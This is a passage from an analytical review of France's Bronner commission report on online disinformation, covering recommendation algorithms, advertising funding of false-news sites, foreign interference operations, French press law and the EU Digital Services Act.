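The last two rows add up to 53.5%, but most of those videos promoted conspiracy theories, notably about "chemtrails", the supposed spraying of poisons from aircraft. The ten search terms included "chemtrails", which Allgaier had chosen as a control. Searches for "climate", "climate change", "climate science" and "global warming" mostly returned videos in line with the science, according to The Guardian's *Most YouTube climate change videos oppose the consensus view* (2019). The less familiar terms "geoengineering" and "climate modification" led to chemtrail videos almost 93% of the time, as Science News Explores' *Climate misinformation may be thriving on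 YouTube* reports, so someone looking up a real scientific term mostly found conspiracy theories. These results support the commission's point about data voids much better than its claim about ordinary searches.

The platforms' harshest response to such groups is to delete their accounts. The commission thought this generally worked. About 11,000 accounts that moved to the video site BitChute after YouTube removed them lost much of their audience. A study of 49 million tweets found that after Twitter banned Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist, and others, their supporters used less toxic language. The commission conceded that people who follow a banned figure to another platform may become more radical. It also wondered whether Donald Trump, who had 89 million Twitter followers before his ban, might be famous enough to make an alternative network succeed. Twitter restored his account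 in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

### What experiments have since found

Much of the commission's evidence on ranking came from observation and leaked documents. Researchers have since altered people's feeds and measured the results.

The first large experiments took place during the 2020 American election campaign, with the cooperation of Facebook's owner, Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil language on Facebook, but they saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly.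 In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 users. This did not measurably change polarisation or belief in false claims. Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of this period, so the ordinary feed may have contained less misinformation than usual.

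More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did change opinions. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 campaign, without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) reports that moving posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed shifted participants' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

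In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in 2026, reports that users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, though their hostility to the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off.

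Later studies of YouTube are less alarming than the commission's evidence. The commission had cited a study led by a former Google engineer, Guillaume Chaslot, as proof that recommendations led to more and more extreme videos. Google's representatives replied at their hearing that problematic content made up less than 1% of viewing time. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues had programs start from real users' viewing histories and then follow only the recommendations. On average, the programs ended up with less partisan videos than the users had chosen. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues offered nearly 9,000 people slanted or balanced recommendations on an imitation of YouTube. The slant had little effect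 on their opinions about policy. However, YouTube had changed its system since Chaslot's work, so these results do not prove him wrong about the earlier version.

These experiments support the commission's caution about echo chambers and, to some extent, its worry about hostile content. But they were short and involved only Americans.

### Turning the ranking off

R3 is the most radical of the recommendations on algorithms. It would switch off popularity counts and algorithmic ranking by default, and instead show users signs of a post's quality, such as its sharing history. Because most people leave default settings alone, this is a much stronger measure than letting users opt out of algorithms that favour popular content, which is how Griffin describes it. Twitter already offered a chronological feed when its representatives met the commission, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) has since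 required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling.

The 2020 experiments count against the half of R3 that calls for a chronological feed. Such a feed may be calmer, but it contained more from untrustworthy sources because no software was ranking them lower. Hiding the counts looks safer, since it would remove a misleading signal without removing any filter. The companies have little reason to do either voluntarily, because people spent much less time on a chronological feed.

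R2 is much weaker. In it, the commission recommends only reflection on how to regulate interface design, including "dark patterns", which manipulate users into choices such as sharing more data than necessary. Griffin complains that the details are very vague, and the text of the recommendation supports her criticism.

In recommendation R4, the commission asked platforms to moderate influencers more attentively, since their posts can do more harm. Platforms tended to do the opposite. The law professor Valère Ndior told the members that moderation was more lenient with public figures than with private individuals. Twitter's representatives said the company might leave up a post that broke its rules if the author's place in society made the post newsworthy.

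### Who counts as an expert

Under R5, platforms would promote experts' accounts and amplify their posts on subjects within their expertise. Under R6, the ranking of content on firmly established subjects should not mislead the public about the state of knowledge. The commission wanted platforms to discuss these subjects with scientific institutions so that the visibility of each opinion would reflect any consensus. Both recommendations need the ranking software that R3 would turn off by default, and the commission did not address this conflict.

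The main objection is that a private company would have to decide who is an expert. Benabou gave the example of Didier Raoult, the Marseille microbiologist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19. Raoult was a well-known specialist in infectious diseases speaking about his own field, so R5 might well have amplified him. R6 is sounder because it relies on what institutions agree on rather than on a person's titles. But it can do little in the first months of an epidemic, when institutions may not yet agree.

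The companies were reluctant. Twitter's representatives said that they had collected authoritative accounts in a special Covid-19 feed, but that it would be difficult to do this more widely, because all users should have the same rights, and neither fame nor expertise guaranteed good behaviour. The commission's members asked Google whether it would regularly meet the academies of science and medicine to agree on statements to promote. According to the minutes, its representatives answered that they did not want to delete dissenting videos, which did not directly address the question.

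R7 is the commission's safeguard against excessive moderation. Organised groups sometimes report an opponent's account all at once to get it suspended, and the commission asks platforms to analyse such "swarm" reports more closely. Its members told LinkedIn's representatives that many doctors had lost their accounts after opponents of vaccination reported them together, and the company conceded that there might have been mistakes. R7 would help in such cases, but it would not help someone whom the platform itself has wrongly ranked below the experts.

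### How advertisers pay without knowing it

Chapter 3 of the commission's report covers how disinformation is funded. Many disinformation sites get part of their income from programmatic advertising, in which companies pay to reach a type of person rather than to appear on a chosen site.

A car manufacturer that wants to reach men in their forties near Lyon might hire an agency, which enters this profile and a budget into an automatic buying system. When a man who fits the profile opens a page on a conspiracy site, an advertising technology company auctions the empty space on it. The buying system bids, wins and displays the advertisement, all in about 120 to 150 milliseconds. The site gets its share of the price, the technology company keeps a percentage, and nobody at the car manufacturer has seen the site's name. The Bronner commission put the number of such auctions in France at 15 to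 20 billion a day.

A 2017 French decree requires sellers of advertising space to tell advertisers how they avoid illegal or damaging sites, but they do not have to list every site where an advertisement may appear. Agencies sell "brand safety" tools, which keep advertisements away from pornography or arms sales. These tools mostly overlook disinformation that is not clearly illegal, so a company can pay for protection and still fund a conspiracy site. The commission mentioned a cancer research foundation whose advertising had helped fund a site offering "alternative" cancer treatments.

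Some advertisers know that their money funds false information and accept it, while others would rather not find out. In 2018, a company selling services against disinformation offered a free audit to more than 200 affected advertisers, and fewer than 10% accepted. Sleeping Giants France, a collective that alerts advertisers, had more success, receiving nearly 2,000 positive replies in four years.

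### How much money is involved

Estimates of how much misinformation sites earn from advertising vary widely. NewsGuard, working with the audience measurement company Comscore, put their programmatic advertising revenue at $2.6 billion a year worldwide. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit organisation, estimated $76 million for the European Union in 2020. A year earlier, it had estimated $235 million for 20,000 sites worldwide, about an eleventh of NewsGuard's figure. The commission printed all three estimates without discussing the gap, which probably reflects different lists of sites and different definitions.

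Both organisations also have an interest in a large estimate, which helps make the case for their lists. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, and GDI promotes its own as a way to cut off funding. The commission then recommended both organisations' lists by name, along with those of Storyzy, whose founders had spoken to it. That interest does not make the figures wrong, but the commission should have mentioned it.

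The commission's figure for the total harm is even weaker. It cited a study published by the cybersecurity company CHEQ as showing that false information costs the American economy about $78 billion a year. But $39 billion of the losses the commission then listed were possible losses on stock markets around the world.

### Lists, audits and crowdfunding

In R8, the commission mainly recommends that advertisers, agencies and above all advertising technology companies use regularly updated lists of sites to exclude or include. Public bodies and state-owned companies would set an example by advertising only on approved sites. Technology companies might have to warn clients who used no exclusion list, and news sites would stop carrying sponsored links to clickbait. The commission had found such a link, to an article making doubtful health claims, on the website of the public radio station France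 Culture.

People the commission consulted thought only about 1,200 sites worldwide posed the highest risk, so a few large companies could cut off much of the money. Most of these companies already had rules against funding such sites but often did not apply them. At the hearing, Google's representatives acknowledged that disinformation producers used its services to earn advertising money. When asked why they did not use lists such as Storyzy's, they said they had their own team, but that new sites kept replacing old ones.

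Lists raise the same difficulty as R5, because a private company decides which publications deserve an income. Another part of R8 avoids this. Companies that promote themselves as socially responsible might have to commission a yearly independent audit and publish the address of every site where their advertisements had appeared. Customers and journalists could then judge for themselves instead of relying on ratings.

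Besides earning money from advertising, disinformation producers sell books, courses and clothing, and collect donations through crowdfunding platforms such as Tipeee, some of which have hosted dubious projects. R9 would have these platforms state what they do to avoid funding hatred or disinformation. It would also encourage them, perhaps with a tax reduction, to consult companies that rate sites or to obtain a recognised label. R8 would have little effect on a site that relies on donations from its readers, who, unlike the car manufacturer, know what they are funding.

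Public money also helps fund a few publications that regularly spread false information or incite hatred. Their official recognition as political and general news entitles them to cheaper postage, a VAT rate of 2.1% and direct subsidies. The commission noted that a reform of the rules was under discussion and made no recommendation of its own.

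## Foreign interference and the legal responsibility of platforms

Cutting off advertising money does little against disinformation funded by a foreign state. The commission covered this kind of disinformation in chapter 4 of its report, and in chapter 5 it asked what the law can require of people who spread false news and of the platforms that carry it.

### From the American election to the MacronLeaks

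The Bronner commission traced the problem to the mid-2010s, when the Islamic State used social networks to recruit, raise money and organise travel to Syria. European governments found they had little power to make platforms stop its propaganda. Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election still surprised both the American government and the platforms. The commission calls this threat "hybrid" because it combined several kinds of attack. Hackers targeted voter registers and stole Democratic Party emails, which WikiLeaks published. Automated accounts and "troll farms" spread divisive messages about guns, police violence and racism, alongside targeted advertisements, state media and human contacts.

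Two days before Macron won the French presidency in 2017, documents hacked from his campaign, known as the "MacronLeaks", appeared online. According to Euronews' report *Macron*, automated accounts were involved, which raised questions about groups linked to Russia, but Moscow denied any part in it. Fear of interference also led France to cancel electronic voting for its citizens abroad that year. The commission says this happened for the presidential election, but the article it cites is about the legislative elections.

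In 2020 Turkey ran a campaign that exploited Macron's remarks about the cartoons the murdered teacher Samuel Paty had shown his class. The campaign helped persuade the French government to create Viginum.

### Actors, behaviour and content

The commission classified disinformation operations using a scheme by Camille François, then at the network analysis company Graphika. She distinguishes manipulative actors, who hide their identity and intentions; deceptive behaviour, such as using fake accounts to make a message look popular; and harmful content, which is the hardest of the three to define. An operation counts as foreign interference if the actor is a foreign power or works for one.

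Foreign interference is often difficult to establish. A foreign state may get a French activist to pass on its material. A businessman may run a campaign to win a government's favour without being its agent. A state broadcaster may openly publish unpleasant but lawful material, which then spreads because people like it.

Viginum's representatives told the commission that they intervene when misleading content threatens the nation's fundamental interests and someone is spreading it artificially, deliberately and on a large scale. They also look for a foreign actor, but can establish foreign involvement only as their work progresses. According to the minutes of the hearings, collecting the data can take about four months, so an election may be over before anyone knows who was responsible.

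The platforms looked for different things. François told the members that Twitter disclosed an operation only if it could link it to a state, whereas Facebook acted against any coordinated "inauthentic" behaviour. Google had published no clear definition. She also warned that the companies were losing interest. Twitter had not updated its public archive of foreign operations for nine months.

### Publicity and retaliation

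Governments and platforms often respond to foreign interference by publicly exposing the operation. This alerts people and sends a diplomatic message, but the commission warned that it can draw attention to content hardly anyone had seen. Politicians can also misuse accusations of interference against their opponents.

A recent case supports the warning about attention. In the summer of 2026, pro-Russian actors published fakes about Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal ahead of the 2027 presidential election. Very few internet users saw the fakes directly, but the media covered them widely, according to RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026). Some operations count on such coverage. The one known as Matriochka sends fakes to journalists and asks them to fact-check them. However, voters cannot discount a manipulation they do not know about. The French state has become more outspoken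 and now publicly rebuts false attacks through an account called "French Response", as a deputy noted at the Assemblée nationale.

The commission also warned about France's own online influence operations. In October 2021 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, announced a doctrine for them. The forces would detect and counter attacks, but also practise deception, in the military sense of misleading an enemy into acting against its own interests. General Didier Tisseyre, who headed the cyber defence command, assured the commission that his forces only responded to attacks, did nothing on French territory and could not invent false news in retaliation. His example of deception was making an enemy expect a different operation.

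The commission still had some concerns. Soldiers and civilians use the same networks, so nobody can be sure an operation will reach only its military target, and other groups can copy the methods. The commission's strongest evidence is a 2020 report by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, cited in a footnote, on rival French and Russian operations aimed at African audiences. Facebook had linked the French accounts to people associated with the French military.

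In R13, the commission therefore proposed asking the defence ethics committee to examine the doctrine, including the audiences, methods and stories the forces might choose. Stéphane Duguin, who ran the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, had told the commission that ethical and democratic supervision of such operations was an illusion, because tools leak and content escapes control. If he is right, R13 is too weak, because the committee could say which operations are acceptable but could not contain their effects.

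The other recommendations in chapter 4 are mainly about cooperation:

- R10 asks for an analysis of past campaigns against French democracy and a system for platforms, institutions and researchers to react quickly to new ones. François had pointed out that France, unlike the United States, had never properly studied the attacks on its own elections.
- R11 would adapt OpenCTI, a public tool for exchanging data on cyberattacks, so that trusted researchers, journalists, platforms and officials could share data on disinformation.
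- R12 would coordinate ministries, because cyberattacks and disinformation often come together.
- R14 would create an EU crisis mechanism, with exercises to prepare for it.
- R15 proposes a working group at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, to agree minimum standards for all platforms.

### How operations have changed

In May 2025 Viginum published an analysis of Storm-1516, a Russian network to which it attributed 77 operations since 2023. The network makes fake reports and testimonies, sometimes with actors or AI-generated images and voices, and passes them through paid accounts and imitation news sites to obscure their origin. It can invent its material, whereas the MacronLeaks required a successful hack.

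Viginum found four cases of foreign interference in the municipal elections of March 2026. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told IRIS (2026), a French institute for international relations, that Storm-1516 and Matriochka were behind two of them and newly emerging operations were behind the others. Viginum also described an operation, Rokh Solis, that tried to polarise the public by exploiting the Muslim community. It went beyond the internet, with a TikTok account promoting actions in Paris and an X account publicising posters in Marseille. Few people saw the operation online, despite repeated attempts to amplify it artificially.

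Generative AI lowers the cost of repeated interference attempts. In their report for the Assemblée nationale, Laetitia Saint-Paul and Alain David stress how quickly and cheaply it produces false information, which deepfakes and automated chatbots then spread. AI can also maintain false background material that supports a story. Atlantico's *La guerre cognitive menée par la Russie contre l'Occident* (2026) describes documents, authenticated by Bloomberg, from a Russian agency that targeted French politicians, created fake Wikipedia pages and used AI to keep the pages looking active.

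By October 2026, Viginum had identified about a hundred foreign operations aimed at the 2027 election, according to Public Sénat's *Protéger face aux ingérences numériques étrangères* (2026). That number counts attempts, and the cases above suggest that many of them reach hardly anyone. The Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan's *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026) calls Viginum essential but purely reactive. The government has since given the service more resources, according to Paquette's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026). Under the national strategy for 2026 to 2030, the SGDSN, the defence and security secretariat that oversees Viginum, plans to involve digital platforms and AI services. The strategy has much in common with R10 and R12, but several parliamentary inquiries had also examined the subject by then.

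### When false news is a crime

Chapter 5 starts from the principle that people are allowed to say false things. Benabou told the commission that people have a right to lie and no legal duty to tell the truth. The members agreed that punishing all false news would violate the French constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. They wanted the law to cover only a narrow and especially harmful category of false news, and thought France had defined that category well in 1881.

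Article 27 of France's 1881 press law punishes publishing false news in bad faith if it has disturbed the public peace or is liable to do so. The courts have narrowed the offence by defining "news" as the announcement of a recent event to people who do not yet know of it, so a comment on a story already in circulation does not count.

In R16, the commission recommended keeping article 27 as it is, both as a basis for prosecutions and as the definition of false news that platforms could remove without unjustly restricting free expression. R17 would let associations that fight false news join criminal cases as civil parties. The members hoped this would bring more cases and so clearer case law on social networks.

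The commission also mentioned article 411-10 of the penal code as protection against foreign interference. The article punishes anyone who serves a foreign power by giving false information to the French civil or military authorities. An operation aimed at voters does not obviously fall under it.

Recommendation R18 would add civil liability for anyone who harmed someone by knowingly spreading false news online, and for anyone who knowingly passed it on. The court would consider the victim's financial loss and moral harm, how far and fast the news spread, and the author's audience and popularity.

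### One false post, two courts

Suppose an influencer with 300,000 followers announces that a campsite in the Ardèche has closed for the summer, knowing this is untrue. Two million people see the post, and the campsite's owner loses €20,000 in bookings.

A prosecutor using article 27 could show publication, false news and bad faith, but the case would probably fail because news of a closed campsite hardly threatens the public peace. If the post also claimed that the state had requisitioned the site to house 500 migrants, it might be a crime even if nobody protested, because the courts recognise a risk of tension between citizens as a disturbance. If the post only commented on a rumour that everyone in the area had already heard, it might not count as news.

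Under R18, the owner could sue over either version, because she would only have to prove that the influencer knew the news was false and that it harmed her. Defamation law would not help her much, since the post accuses her of nothing. The €20,000 would be the starting point for damages, and the post's reach and his popularity could increase them. A friend with 50 followers who shared the post knowing it was false would also be liable, presumably for much less, but followers would owe nothing if they believed it.

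The commission did not explain how a post's popularity should affect the damages. French civil law normally compensates only the victim's loss. If the post's reach has already increased that loss, counting reach again would turn compensation into a kind of fine.

French civil courts also accept cases about content posted abroad more readily than criminal courts do, provided people in France can see it and some of the harm occurs there. But the claimant would still have to find the author, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to pay damages.

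### What platforms would have to do

Courts are too slow to stop a post that spreads within hours, so the commission turned to the regulator. The 2018 law on information manipulation let the CSA, Arcom's predecessor, make recommendations to platforms about false news, but not punish them. A 2021 law allowed fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but it covered other serious illegal content.

Recommendation 19 would let anyone complain to Arcom that a platform had ignored a report of dangerous false news. Arcom would not order the post's removal, but could require the platform to explain its actions and cooperate on a remedy. Chapter 5 would also let people complain when a platform removed their own posts. The final list of recommendations omits this second kind of complaint, although it is the part of the proposal that protects free expression.

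The remaining recommendations concerned the DSA, which the EU was still negotiating, or arrangements alongside it. The commission called for good conditions for researchers who needed platforms' data (R20). It wanted the DSA to explicitly require platforms' moderation to cover false news liable to disturb public order (R21). It also proposed "co-regulation" (R23), in which regulators would set principles, a group including platforms and civil society would turn them into standards, and regulators would check the results.

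Recommendation R22 would create an independent body of experts to judge whether a disputed post was punishable false news. The chapter describes the body's opinion as advisory, but under the recommendation itself, platforms would promise to follow it. In a stronger version, people who reported a post would also agree not to sue before the experts had answered.

Ndior questioned the need for another independent body. France already had Viginum, the police reporting service Pharos and the courts, and the DSA was on its way. He thought the priority was to sort out their overlapping roles. Yet in the same hearing he supported an independent authority to coordinate the fight against disinformation. He therefore seems to object to adding a body whose role is unclear, as R22 would do.

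### Macron's answer and Griffin's objection

When Macron received the report in January 2022, he said that people who spread false news should answer for it, if necessary in court. He suggested new laws to make platforms, influencers and others with large online audiences accountable in the way journalists are, and wanted the same for foreign media broadcasting in France, Euronews reported. His suggestions are close to the report's recommendations R18, which makes popularity a factor in damages, and R4, on influencers.

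Griffin found the legal chapter the most worrying part of the report. She considers article 27 too vague to satisfy human rights law, especially as it requires no actual disturbance, and points out that the commission gave no evidence that such penalties work. Ndior had defended the same broad wording because it can adapt to new technology. Both arguments have some merit, but the lack of evidence seriously weakens the case for R16.

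Griffin also fears that R18 would lead platforms to delete lawful posts. Once someone tells a platform that a post is false, leaving it online could count as spreading it knowingly. The draft leaves unclear whether a complaint is enough to establish such knowledge, so a cautious company would probably delete the post rather than risk liability. The commission could have prevented this by limiting R18 to authors and users.

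Her criticism of chapter 4 is less fair. She cites its heading on the "militarisation" of the information space as a sign that the commission favoured a security-minded response, but in that passage the members warned that France's own military operations might make the threat worse.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Several of its articles resemble the Bronner commission's proposals.

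| Commission's proposal | The DSA as adopted |
|---|---|
| R14: EU crisis mechanism | Article 36: in a serious threat to public security or health, the European Commission can require the largest platforms to act |
| R19: complaints to Arcom | Article 53: users can complain to a national coordinator, which in France is Arcom |
| R20: data for researchers | Article 40: approved researchers can obtain data to study systemic risks |
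| R21: false news named | No article names it; articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate, elections and public security |
| R22: experts whose opinion platforms follow | Article 21: users can take disputes to certified bodies, whose decisions are not binding |
| R23: co-regulation | Article 45: voluntary codes of conduct |

The Bronner report's influence does not explain most of the similarities between its recommendations and the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission's 2020 draft of the act already provided for complaints, dispute bodies and data access, and the report's recommendation R20 cites the draft article by number. Negotiators added the act's crisis mechanism after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

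R21 is a better test, because the draft DSA contained nothing so specific. Although France chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2022, when negotiators settled the text, the articles do not mention false news. Disinformation appears only in the recitals, which explain the law's purpose. France can still treat false news covered by the French article 27 as illegal content, since the DSA leaves that definition partly to national law. Griffin had feared that R21 would extend the French rule to the whole EU, but it did not.

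Article 53 also gives Arcom less power than R19 would have. Many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Arcom must pass most complaints about them to the Irish regulator, while the European Commission supervises how the largest platforms handle systemic risks. The CSA had raised this problem at its hearing and argued that regulators in the countries affected should have a say.

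The European Commission imposed its first DSA fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for three breaches: a misleading blue tick for paying users, poor information about advertising and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The third breach shows that platforms can be fined for failing to meet the obligation behind R20. The Commission did not fine X for failing to remove false information.

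Voluntary commitments have proved less durable. X left the EU's code of practice on disinformation in 2023. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. François had told the commission in 2021 that platforms' efforts weakened once political pressure eased. Recommendation R23 would face the same difficulty because it depends on the platforms' lasting cooperation.

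### French law since the report

French lawmakers have done more about foreign interference than about false news in general. A law of July 2024 made foreign interference an aggravating circumstance in criminal cases and introduced checks on people who lobby for foreign interests. The États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on the news media launched by Macron, published its report in September 2024. Like the commission, it called for more teaching of critical thinking and media literacy, but many others had too.

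On 22 July 2026 the government presented a bill on foreign interference in democratic life (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères*, 2026). According to the impact study (Sénat, *Étude d'impact*, 2026), article 1 would create an urgent court procedure to remove false information that harms certain fundamental interests of the nation. Article 2 would extend France's 2018 urgent procedure to all elections, and article 3 would increase penalties for spreading false information around elections.

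The commission had preferred to build on article 27 rather than add new offences. Article 1 of the bill departs from R16 because its test is the nation's fundamental interests, not the public peace. It was probably drawn instead from a Sénat committee of inquiry, which in 2024 proposed a very similar procedure for false content linked to foreign interference. The bill's measures on false information concern removal and punishment, not the damages in R18. The Conseil d'État's opinion on the bill, *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026), refers back to the Conseil's 2018 advice that many French laws already deal with false information, though in a scattered way. The commission had quoted that advice.

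Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister responsible for the bill, had appeared before the commission in November 2021, when he was national intelligence coordinator. He said that foreign and domestic manipulation overlap because people in France may support or relay foreign campaigns. This overlap makes laws against interference risky for free expression. Atlantico's *Délit d'ingérence intérieure* (2026), a hostile commentary on a July 2026 Senate report, objects to the vague idea of "internal interference", which it sees as a way to police opinion.

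The Senate was examining the bill in October 2026, six months before the presidential election. Senators thought it did not go far enough, according to *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d'opérations » numériques d'ingérences étrangères* (David, 2026).
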